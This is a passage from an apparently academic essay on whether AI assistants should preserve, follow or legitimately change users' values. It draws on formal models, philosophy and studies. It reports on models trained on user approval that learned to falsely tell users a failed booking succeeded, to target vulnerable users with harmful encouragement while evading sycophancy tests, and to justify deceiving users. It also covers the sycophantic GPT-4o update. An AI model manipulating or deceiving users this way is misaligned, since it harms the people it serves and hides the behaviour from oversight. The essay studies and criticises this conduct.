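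Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait. In a version of their example with invented numbers, a trusting reader scores an ordinary article at 2 and clickbait at 3. The first clickbait article disillusions her, and from then on she scores ordinary articles at 0 and clickbait at 1. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click always chooses clickbait, for a total of 12 over ten steps. Ordinary articles would have totaled 20. A system with a longer horizon could account for the later loss, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The safest horizon therefore depends on the kind of influence, and a single assistant may be capable of many kinds.

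The myopic objective counts only the next step. An assistant with this objective would never convert the original Bob, because he scores exposure at −100. But if a friend converted him, the assistant would keep showing him the material, because he would then want it at every step. The objective is also a poor one for an assistant meant to be useful over years, since helping Alice lower her blood pressure may require some unwelcome suggestions now. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic.

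The final-reward objective goes the other way and lets the person judge everything in hindsight:

$$V_{\text{final}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_H}(x_0) + R_{\theta_H}(x_1) + \cdots + R_{\theta_H}(x_{H-1}) \mid \pi\right].$$

This has some appeal because people often understand their choices better afterwards. But the assistant can influence which version of the person judges it. Over a single step, it gets +10 from the original Bob if it leaves him alone. If it shows him the material, it converts him and gets +100 from the converted Bob, and his earlier objection doesn't count.

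| Objective | If Bob starts with his original views | If Bob starts as a convert |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him if the horizon is at least three steps | Keeps him converted |
| Final reward | Converts him even over one step | Keeps him converted |
| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Keeps him converted |

Carroll and colleagues compare final reward with the standard method for training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read a model's replies and choose the ones they prefer, and training makes that kind of reply more likely. By the time they choose, they may already have read a reply that flatters them or hides something from them.

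### What models learn from users' approval

These results concern ideal planners, and real training might never find such strategies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played its users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained Llama on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

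In conversations resembling therapy, some simulated users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs. The model responded safely at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage these plans. In another task, a booking tool failed without the user seeing, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then changed the therapy task so that only 2% of users might approve of harmful replies. The model learned to recognise those users from background details and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely detected the change.

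Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, however, the model began to talk users out of their trips instead of lying to them, which was harder to detect.

The experiment shows that a model trained on approval can learn to find people's weak spots. It is weaker evidence that such training teaches a model to change what people value, because most of the simulated users already wanted what the model learned to encourage, and their conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm. The theorem's prediction about long horizons therefore remains untested.

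A model trained with simulated users may also learn the simulator's quirks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes this problem in agents trained to carry out tasks. Predictable feedback led to high training scores that hid a loss of robustness, and making the simulated users more varied helped. Some of the manipulation that Williams and colleagues observed might therefore not work on people.

There is some evidence that what models learn from simulated approval carries over to real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content, such as false claims about products, became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Real people chose one trained model's product descriptions over those of its untrained version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). However,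 the harmful behaviour often remained rare, and it did not always increase. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while in the other's it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained versions of the company's chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. They gave this goal either a moderate or a large weight alongside helpfulness and safety. In live use, the reactions were 9.7% more frequent than with a baseline version at the moderate weight and 28% more frequent at the large one. They remained rare even at the large weight, rising from about 0.10% to 0.128% of messages. Helpfulness scores, which came from a separate model trained on experts' judgements, fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

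The chatbot became more cheerful, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. In the version with the large weight, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Both altered versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. These changes are far from a scheme to reshape anyone's values, and ending conversations early might even reduce dependence. Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently, so their results neither confirm nor rule out the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

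The other case reached far more people. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI thought this and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small trial liked it.

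In both cases, training on approval changed how an assistant treated real people. Neither company reported measuring whether the users' own values changed, and the simulations can't show whether they did.

### What a defender can still say

A defender of following people's values can reply that these failures come from treating approval as the goal. In an assistance game, a thumbs up is only evidence about what the person wants. An assistant that lied about a booking would gain nothing, because the user wants a seat on the plane and still doesn't have one. This reply works well against deception and much flattery, but it doesn't help with Bob, because his satisfaction after his conversion is real. The assistant could know exactly what he wants at every moment and still best achieve its goal by converting him.

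Developers of recommender systems sometimes defend direct feedback more strongly. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, argues that users' responses reflect their real preferences and are harder to game than a model's prediction of those responses. In live tests, training on direct responses increased time in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for the predictive model. This is a reasonable argument against relying on a flawed prediction, but the developers have an interest in the result, and extra time in the app can't show whether the system met its users' preferences or changed them.

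Another reply is to measure satisfaction over a longer period. OpenAI, in its first statement on the failed update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help where people come to regret what they first liked, as with clickbait. It would not prevent a change that leaves them content in the long run, and the horizon theorem implies that it could make such a change more worthwhile to cause.

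Developers can also balance approval against other standards, as Meta did with experts' ratings of helpfulness. This may well be the most practical protection, but it gives up part of the original case, because the assistant is no longer simply deferring to Alice once experts or the developer decide which of her wishes to discount. Dropping those standards wouldn't remove paternalism, though. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive her for her supposed benefit. This reasoning may not reveal what produced the reply, but it shows that training on approval doesn't reliably teach a model to respect people's choices.

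A more modest defence is that friends and teachers every day help people whose values are changing, and partly change them, without any formula for whose wishes count. Carroll and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging and think that assistants might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs. But a friend has her own views and may tell Bob that he has changed, while an assistant that follows him closely has less basis for disagreeing with him. In the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, people use an assistant more when its model of them is accurate, so the two can go on agreeing with each other while both lose touch with their surroundings. This "trust trap", as the researchers call it, follows from how they chose to model trust, but an assistant that updated its picture of Bob every day would fit the description well.

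## Judging how values change instead of which values result

Anchoring favours Alice's earlier wish for healthy food, and following favours her current wish for a burger. Both policies decide which of her values count by when she held them. On another view, whether her old or new values should count depends on whether the change was legitimate. If she relaxed her diet after reading about nutrition and concluding that she had been too strict, her new values deserve respect. If her assistant wore her down with flattery, they don't, even if she eats the same meals.

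In her 2023 essay series *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. An assistant therefore can't meet this standard just by preserving everyone's current values. If it hid every argument against Alice's diet from her, her values would stay the same, but she would lose the chance to revise them.

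The series compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something in the music, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Since both end up with the same value, any objection to Elsa's change must be about how it happened. The series proposes judging such changes by self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Finley, whose video recommendations gradually produce an obsession with jazz, falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but a company designed the system for its own revenue, and compulsive watching makes it harder to stop. An assistant's influence over several years will probably resemble Finley's case more often than Elsa's.

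In *1. Premise one* (2023), Ammann argues that people do more than uncover values they already had, because if that were all they did, they would reach the same values whatever happened to them. A child who hates violence could grow into a pacifist or into a defender of a strong state, depending on her experiences. This is a reply to the possible objection that Daniel's values never changed because he always wanted pleasure and has only found a new source of it. Ammann also distinguishes replacing a value from adding one and from refining one, as when someone who merely avoided lying starts to avoid misleading people too. The distinction bears on legitimacy because a person who refines a value can still use the old version to judge the new one, but loses that check by replacing it.

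### Changes that people cannot fully foresee

Daniel's behaviour is puzzling because he works towards a value that he doesn't yet have. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. In *Proleptic Reasons*, she describes people who know that their appreciation of something is defective and want to improve it, such as someone learning to appreciate classical music. Such a person can't explain her effort by her present desires alone, because learning to value something new doesn't satisfy the values she already has.

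Callard distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*. A self-cultivator acquires skills or habits that serve her existing values, as when a student learns accounting to earn more. An aspirant acquires new values through her own work, and Callard's main example is a liberal arts education. In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), she considers the objection that this is impossible. If the new values follow from the old ones, the person hasn't really changed, and if they don't, the change seems accidental, not her own doing. Callard replies that people can partly grasp a value and know that their grasp is partial. Thomason quotes her description of this grasp as "inchoate, anticipatory and indirect" in a review of Callard's *Aspiration*.

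A person's aspirations give an assistant a reason to push them beyond what they enjoy today. Daniel fell asleep at a concert before he learned to like jazz, so a system that learned only from his reactions would have stopped recommending jazz. If he had told his assistant what he was hoping for, it could have encouraged him to keep listening without choosing the value for him.

Some changes allow even less foresight. L. A. Paul uses the term "transformative experience" for an experience that changes a person deeply and permanently, in ways she could hardly have imagined. Becoming a parent is the usual example, and living in an unfamiliar culture can be another. For such a change to be legitimate, it is more reasonable to require that people choose the experience knowing it may change them unpredictably than to require that they know in advance what they will come to value. Under the stricter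 requirement, nobody could legitimately become a parent. Somebody who starts using an assistant to check her spelling and five years later confides in it has never made such a choice.

People can also change without anyone trying to influence them. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they can't have, without choosing to or noticing. He contrasts this with deliberately learning to be content. One sign of adaptive preferences is that people belittle what they can't have, whereas someone practising contentment would learn to appreciate what she has. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who are similarly suspicious of the preferences of whole groups, since unequal power may shape what people want from work or family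 life.

Suppose a lonely man talks to his assistant every evening and says he has never cared much for company. He is sincere and the assistant hasn't manipulated him, so checking for manipulation would reveal no problem. But he may have stopped wanting company because it seemed out of reach, as in Elster's account of sour grapes. To test this, the assistant could relay a neighbour's invitation that is easy to accept. If the man still prefers to stay in, there is more reason to take his preference at face value.

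### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives every self a say. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that a person who makes a decision acts on behalf of all her past, present and future selves, whose values may differ. With one self for each period, her score for an outcome $o$ is

$$U(o) = \alpha_1 U_{\text{past}}(o) + \alpha_2 U_{\text{present}}(o) + \alpha_3 U_{\text{future}}(o),$$

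where each $U$ on the right is how much that self values the whole life described by $o$. The weights $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The future self is whoever she would become in that particular outcome.

If the person choosing isn't sure what will happen, she calculates an expected score using only her present beliefs. Pettigrew averages values but not beliefs because all her selves share the aim of getting the facts right, and her present beliefs already take account of the evidence she has. A past or future self would therefore have a complaint if she ignored what it cares about, but not if she relied on her present beliefs.

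One of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band. She no longer does, and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. The scores below are invented, because Pettigrew gives none for this case.

| | Joins the band | Studies physics |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 10 | 2 |
| Present self | 2 | 8 |
| Future self in that life | 6 | 7 |

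If Blandine gives her past, present and future selves weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the band scores $1 + 1.2 + 1.8 = 4$ and physics scores $0.2 + 4.8 + 2.1 = 7.1$, so she should study physics. If she weights them equally and everything else stays the same, the band scores $18/3 = 6$ and physics scores $17/3 \approx 5.7$, so she should join the band.

Pettigrew would allow both sets of weights. He thinks people should normally give every self some weight, though they may ignore one whose values they find morally abhorrent. They may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to a future self whom the decision will greatly affect. Beyond that, they are free to favour the selves they identify with or to treat all of them alike. This seems right for Blandine, who can settle the matter by deciding how much her old ambition still counts. But an assistant acting on her behalf would have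 to pick the weights, and in doing so might pick her career. It could try to infer them from what she has said and done, but many people have never set such weights, and helping Blandine set hers would be another way of influencing her.

The answer can also depend on how finely someone describes the options. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If the outcome of adopting is described only as "becomes Sophie's parent", adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he splits that outcome by whether Sophie turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and allows for how his values would change as he found out, adopting scores 0. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the man's selves would ever care about. Few people could list all of that, and it is unclear how an assistant would.

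The averaging also takes no account of how a future self came to exist. Suppose the original Bob, who scores each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, has weight $w$, and the converted Bob, who scores it at +100, has the rest. A life of constant exposure then scores

$$-100w + 100(1-w) = 100 - 200w$$

per step. Leaving him alone scores 10, so the rule favours converting him only if $w$ is below 0.45. Diana, whom an AI trainer can nudge off her couch, has exactly the same scores. Any weights that protect Bob will therefore also leave Diana on the couch, unless her energised self gets more weight than the converted Bob does. The obvious reason to give it more is that exercise is a better way to acquire new preferences than a stream of conspiracy theories. In that case, a judgement about legitimacy decides the weights, and the formula only applies it.

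### What a wiser version of the person would want

An assistant could serve an idealised version of a person instead of weighing their actual selves. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that advanced AI should aim at humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" (quoted by Carroll and colleagues) and were more like the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky was writing about collective values, but the same reasoning can apply to one person. Idealised versions of Bob's original and converted selves would both know that the conspiracy theories are false, so they might agree about them.

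In Carroll and colleagues' framework, this means choosing a privileged reward function and scoring every step by it. They object that this choice requires a value judgement. The standard of idealisation already contains such judgements. For example, an older ethical theory appeals to an observer who is fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm. An Alice who merely knew more might leave her savings to her children, while an impartial Alice might give them to strangers. Requiring calm excludes anger, which may be how someone recognises an injustice. Nobody can determine which of these changes would improve Alice's judgement just by learning more about her.

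The phrase about being more like the people they wished to be raises a further difficulty. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and sees no value in frivolity, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Extrapolating from what Giang values would make him more consistently serious, while extrapolating from how he wishes to be would make him value frivolity more. Someone has to decide which of these attitudes has more authority, which is what the idealisation was supposed to do.

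Callard's account adds a reason to doubt that careful extrapolation can reach every worthwhile value. She denies that any rational procedure can derive an aspirant's reasons from the aspirant's current desires. Extrapolating from what Daniel wanted when he fell asleep at the concert might never lead to his later love of jazz. A defender of extrapolation could include his aspirations among the inputs, but would then need to say which aspirations should count.

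There is also no practical way to put a person into an ideal state and ask her what she wants. Even a correct answer could lead to a bad result, since serving one fixed set of values made Derek a miserable poet. Still, parts of the idea survive these objections. For example, an assistant can correct a false claim about a vaccine without a full theory of Bob's ideal self.

### Five conditions on how an assistant may change someone

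Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how values change instead of a single ideal endpoint. The assistant should try to improve the person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions. They present these conditions as one reasonable set, without claiming it is the only correct one.

Inner coherence limits how much the person's wants, goals, identity and values conflict with one another over time. Reflective endorsement requires that, at the end of the period, she doesn't strongly wish some readily available alternative had happened. Epistemic integrity requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences don't grow on average. Empowerment requires the assistant to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants, and to preserve her ability to change her mind. Kanwal and Tran give formulas for all the conditions except empowerment.

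Bounded influence, which is meant to guard against manipulation, has the most developed formula. It compares the person's expected preferences at time $t$ under the assistant's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta_t \mid \pi],\ \mathbb{E}[\theta_t \mid \pi_0]\big).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is her preference state and $d$ measures distance. Each $\Delta(t)$ must stay below a maximum $\delta_{\max}$, and their sum over the period must stay below a budget $B$.

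The sum counts the gap again at every step, so a lasting change of size 1 uses 10 units of the budget over ten months and 60 over five years. Any lasting influence, even a welcome one, would eventually exceed a fixed budget. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person may ever be from her baseline, even if she got there slowly. Comparing averages can also hide influence. If an assistant were equally likely to make someone much more trusting or much less trusting, the two shifts could cancel out and $\Delta(t)$ would be zero.

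Two invented cases show how the five conditions can be used. Mira has avoided her friends for years because she thinks they find her tiresome. She asks her assistant for help, and it suggests that she meet them briefly and then compare what happened with what she had feared. A year later, she values friendship more and solitude less. Tom has lost his job and is angry. His assistant agrees with whatever he says and finds him increasingly extreme material that blames immigrants. A year later, he has joined a militant movement and dropped his old friends.

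| Condition | Mira's therapy | Tom's radicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Passes if early conflict stays tolerable | Probably passes |
| Reflective endorsement | Passes | Passes |
| Epistemic integrity | Passes | Fails if false beliefs drive the change |
| Bounded influence | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline |
| Empowerment | Passes | Fails where the condition applies |

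Tom may well be more coherent than before. He used to resent immigrants while valuing tolerance, and the movement resolved the conflict by removing his tolerance. He also counts as endorsing his new life, because Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the person's final preferences. Mira might even do worse on coherence for a few months, while she both wants to see people and fears it.

Tom's assistant violates epistemic integrity if it has taught him false statistics about crime. But Kanwal and Tran limit this condition to factual errors, so the assistant would not violate it by spreading contempt for immigrants without saying anything false about them. Empowerment is a reason to object to the loss of Tom's friends, who might have helped him reconsider. But it matters most when the assistant is unsure of a person's preferences, and Tom becomes more definite about his every week.

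That leaves bounded influence, which depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. If Mira would have stayed at home without the assistant, her therapy counts as a large influence and may break the limit. It would be well within the limit if the baseline were a year with a human therapist, a choice that Kanwal and Tran's treatment of education would support. Compared with what would have happened without the assistant, the influence on Tom is too large if he would have found a new job and calmed down, but close to zero if his brother would have recruited him anyway. In the second case, an assistant that talked him out of joining would exceed the limit. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone is already heading towards addiction, discrimination or violence.

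The conditions work better together than separately, since Tom's assistant would have to avoid false claims, keep his options open and stay within a sensible budget. Self-determination would help to further distinguish the cases, because Mira asked for the change and could stop after any meeting, whereas Tom wanted someone to agree with him and got a new set of values.

### Formal rules that avoid judging the change

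Carroll and colleagues examine three rules for preventing bad influence without deciding which influences are legitimate. All three use the inaction baseline.

Natural-shifts reward judges each step by the values the person would probably have had at that step without the assistant. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(x_t)\ \middle|\ \pi\right],$$

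where $x_t$ is what happens at step $t$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. If Alice, left alone, would have a 70% chance of still caring about her diet next March, the assistant gives that version of her 70% of the weight when it scores her meals in March. This avoids freezing her at today's values. It gives the assistant no reason to help her develop better values than she would have reached alone, however, and it can still cause harmful influence. Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet if left alone, so the rule pushes him into poetry and ignores his misery there.

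The constrained rule is stricter. The assistant maximises the person's satisfaction at each moment, as in the real-time objective, but only with policies that satisfy

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

In this condition, $\xi^\theta$ is the path of her evaluative states, so the assistant must not change the probability of any path she might take. It can't convert Bob, because a single exposure moves him off his natural path. It also can't get Diana off the couch. Since $\theta$ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, even teaching Alice some chemistry or cheering her up could break the constraint.

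The remaining rule allows influence if every reachable self agrees to it. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score of the policy by the values $\theta$. Each self the person could become must rate the assistant's policy at least as highly as its absence. Among such policies, the assistant then picks one that no other permitted policy improves on for some selves without making it worse for others.

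For Bob, this rules out every policy that includes an exposure. Each exposure lowers the original Bob's total, so he vetoes it, however much the converted Bob would welcome it. Diana's scores are the same, so the tired Diana vetoes every nudge. Carroll and colleagues work out what each rule recommends in these cases, in the clickbait example, and in the case of Charlie, whom an assistant can frighten into drinking more water.

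| | Natural shifts | Constrained | Every reachable self agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Diana | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone | Leaves her alone |
| Derek | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Clickbait reader | Shows clickbait | Shows ordinary articles | Shows ordinary articles |
| Charlie | Frightens him | Leaves him alone | Frightens him |

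Ordinary articles are the baseline in the clickbait example, so the constrained rule never departs from inaction, and the rule of universal agreement does so only for Charlie. That exception is not reassuring, because the rule doesn't account for whether Charlie would be better off never becoming anxious. It applies each version's preferences separately, and every version of Charlie would rather drink two units of water than one. The anxious Charlie is anxious whichever amount he drinks, so his anxiety doesn't count against the plan.

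Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no action that every self would accept, developers should ask whether to build it at all. That is sensible advice for a machine that mainly spreads conspiracy theories, but it is less convincing for a tutor or a therapist. The longer someone uses an assistant, the more selves she could become, and a single reachable self who hated exercise could veto all of Diana's training. Even selves reachable only through addiction or abuse would have a veto. An assistant that did nothing for this reason would prevent the legitimate changes that Ammann wants to protect.

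### Education, manipulation and approval after the fact

One objection to judging the process is that the same mathematics can describe education and manipulation, as Carroll and colleagues illustrate with Bob and Diana. A defender can reply that the scores leave out what distinguishes the two. Carroll and colleagues prove that a developer can express any objective in an ordinary Markov decision process by storing the full history of the interaction in its state. That history could record whether the assistant lied, offered opposing arguments or made it hard to leave, so a machine could in principle treat education and manipulation differently. People would still have to decide which histories to reward.

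Callard's account of education offers part of an answer, since an aspiring student changes through her own work. But children learn to share long before they can aspire to generosity. Kanwal and Tran trace the defence of such training to Aristotle, who thought moral education should shape desires through habit. If legitimate change had to be self-directed from the start, most upbringing would be illegitimate. The best defence of upbringing is probably that it gives children abilities they later need to question it. This defence does little to justify an assistant that shapes an adult without asking, because the adult already has those abilities.

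The other objection is that the self who approves of a change may be a product of it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented), proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people with full information and clear thinking would judge themselves better off afterwards. Paul and Sunstein later noticed that this test fails when a nudge changes people's values. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges him into adopting a child when he would rather stay childless. He bonds with the child and is sincerely glad it happened, but his approval comes from values that the nudge gave him.

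Asking people both before and after seems to solve this, yet Pettigrew finds a case where it fails. Suppose he values a childless life at 120 and a parent's life at 128. If he adopts, he will value them at 8 and 12. He prefers parenthood at both times, so he would approve of the nudge at both times, although he would end up with a life that he values at only 12. Pettigrew therefore applies the test to weighted scores. With three-quarters of the weight on his present self, adopting scores

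$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 128 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 12 = 99,$$

which is less than the 120 he gets by staying childless.

The same method has a less comfortable result in the original case, where he values a childless life at 12 and a parent's life at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once he had a child. Adopting now scores $\tfrac{3}{4} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 128 = 38$, and Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge him into it. With these weights, any future value above 24 would outweigh his present reluctance. An assistant that could make people intensely fond of something could therefore justify many such nudges. Pettigrew would let people discount future selves they don't recognise, but the assistant may know only roughly how much weight people give those selves.

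Another reply is that everyone's values have causes. The original Bob's distaste for conspiracy theories came from his parents, friends and school, and nobody thinks this disqualifies it. Approval is suspicious when the process behind it would have produced it whether or not the change was good. Elsa's cult could presumably have made her hate jazz with the same conviction, so her love of jazz is weak evidence that the music is good.

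Suppose 90% of clients who benefit from a course of therapy approve of it afterwards, as do 30% of those who don't benefit. A client's approval then triples the odds that the therapy helped her. If an assistant gets approval from 95% of the users it helps and 95% of those it doesn't, a user's approval leaves the odds unchanged. Reflective endorsement can therefore be evidence that a change was good, but it isn't decisive. Mira's approval counts for something because she could have found the meetings unbearable and said so. Tom's counts for less because his assistant agreed with him at every step, and by the end he had no friends left who might have told him otherwise.

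## Arguments that stable values are the wrong aim or out of reach

Anchoring a person's values, following them and judging how they change are all ways of limiting what an assistant does to its user. Some researchers think this is the wrong aim, because any good working relationship changes both parties. Others doubt that such limits can hold, arguing that values drift from one generation to the next whatever anyone intends, or that institutions will stop serving human values once they can run without people.

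### An assistant that tries to change its user's mind

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose that an assistant should estimate a person's hidden state of mind and choose some of its actions to change it. For example, their robot could detect that its user was losing trust in it, then slow down or explain its movements to win that trust back, whereas a conventional robot might do every job at full speed.

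They model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the machine can't see part of the current state. The state is $s_t = (e_t, p_t)$. The task state $e_t$ covers things like where everyone is standing and how much work remains. The person's internal state $p_t$ covers her trust, expectations, comfort and so on. The assistant has only cues to $p_t$, such as her words, face and posture, so it keeps a belief $b_t$, which gives a probability to every possible state. After taking action $a_t$ and observing $o_{t+1}$, it revises that belief:

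$$b_{t+1}(s') = \eta\, Z(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state after the action, $Z$ is the probability of the observed cue in that state, and $\eta$ makes the updated probabilities add up to 1. Suppose Alice's assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that she trusts it. It explains a decision, which wins over 40% of distrustful users and loses no trusting ones, so its estimate rises to 70%. Then Alice frowns. If 20% of trusting users and 60% of distrustful ones would frown at this point, the estimate falls to $0.14/(0.14+0.18)$, or about 44%.

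The reward has two parts,

$$R(e, p, a) = \langle r_{\text{task}}(e, a),\ r_{\text{sat}}(e, p, a) \rangle,$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards progress on the task and $r_{\text{sat}}$ rewards the person's satisfaction with the interaction. The policy that is best for one part is often not best for the other, so someone has to decide how much speed to give up for how much satisfaction.

Tsoi and colleagues also count waiting as an action, since an assistant that does nothing may lose its user's trust. This makes an inaction baseline even harder to choose, because silence can influence someone who relies on the assistant.

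So far they have tested only the premise that a robot's behaviour can predictably change what people think of it. In a preliminary study, students took turns remotely driving Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, around still and moving obstacles. The researchers told each driver to steer either competently or incompetently, without defining these words, and did not tell the observers which. The rank correlation between instructed and perceived competence, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.69 for observers and 0.78 for drivers. The drivers' figure is weaker evidence because they knew their instructions.

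The study measured perception, not values, and a student can decide that a robot is clumsy without changing her values. A person also did all the steering, so no machine estimated or deliberately influenced anyone's state of mind. Tsoi and colleagues leave models of long-term value drift to future work.

### Alignment in both directions

The proposal belongs to a wider programme of bidirectional alignment. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) review more than 400 papers, mostly from 2019 to January 2024, and object that alignment research often treats its task as static and one-way. They define bidirectional alignment as two connected processes. "Aligning AI to humans" means training, steering and customising AI according to what people specify. "Aligning humans to AI" means supporting people as they adapt their thinking and behaviour to AI.

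The second phrase includes helping people understand and criticise AI, even though it sounds like reshaping people to suit machines. If Alice learns that her assistant invents calorie counts and starts checking them, she has adapted to it without changing her values. But Shen and colleagues expect people's values and goals to evolve as they use AI. That is a good reason to study such changes, though it doesn't show which to welcome.

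*Co-Alignment* (2025) reports a test in which both parties adapted, with a limit on how much they could change. Mutual adaptation made the pair 23% more robust in unfamiliar conditions, and the signals they developed themselves worked 84% better than handcrafted ones. But the test used surrogates instead of people, and it measured how well the two worked together. A pair can work together smoothly even when the influence is harmful, as Tom and his assistant did while it helped to radicalise him. *Co-Alignment* acknowledges that a technical limit on influence doesn't settle how much influence is appropriate.

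*Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (Davis, 2026), which is mainly about creative work, goes further and treats the interaction itself as the main thing to study. This could help explain how a drawing came about. It is less useful for values, because Tom is the one who has to live without his old friends, even if he and the assistant produced that outcome together.

### Good and bad influence by the same means

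Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge a serious difficulty they call "influential inseparability". An assistant that can improve someone's state of mind can use the same means to worsen it.

Their account of satisfaction shows how easily this could happen. It draws on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they expected. They suggest that an assistant might sometimes try to exceed low expectations. Suppose Alice's satisfaction is her assistant's performance minus what she expected. The assistant performs at 7 and she expects 8, so her satisfaction is −1. It could work harder and perform at 9, which would raise her satisfaction to +1, or it could persuade her to expect only 5, which would raise it to +2. If the assistant's score is its performance plus her satisfaction, working harder scores 10 and lowering her expectations scores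 9. If satisfaction counts three times as much, working harder scores 12 and lowering her expectations scores 13.

Tsoi and colleagues reply that the assistant will influence people anyway, so leaving this influence out of the model only makes it harder to control. With a model that includes it, developers could limit how fast the assistant changes someone's trust or penalise the assistant for reducing that person's autonomy.

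The first part of this reply is convincing. Williams and colleagues gave their chatbot no explicit model of its users' minds, yet it learned to identify the few who might approve of harmful responses. But the reply does not separate whether the assistant should represent a person's state of mind from whether it should earn reward for changing it. A developer could have the assistant estimate Alice's trust solely so that it can warn her when she relies on it too much. Rewarding it for her satisfaction brings back the incentive to make her easier to please, and a better model of her mind would help it do so.

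The proposed safeguards would also allow large changes that happen slowly and miss changes in anything they don't measure. On a hundred-point scale of trust, a limit of one point a month still allows a change of sixty points in five years, and it would not detect a change in what Alice cares about. Influence that nobody models is worse than influence modelled in order to restrain it, but it may well be better than influence modelled in order to increase satisfaction.

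A long trial could test this by giving people either an assistant that models and manages their trust or one that doesn't, and tracking their values as well as their satisfaction. The results would support Tsoi and colleagues if trust rose and fell with the assistant's actual reliability, and if people still approved after learning how it had influenced them. The results would count against them if satisfaction rose but performance didn't improve.

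### Hanson on unaligned descendants

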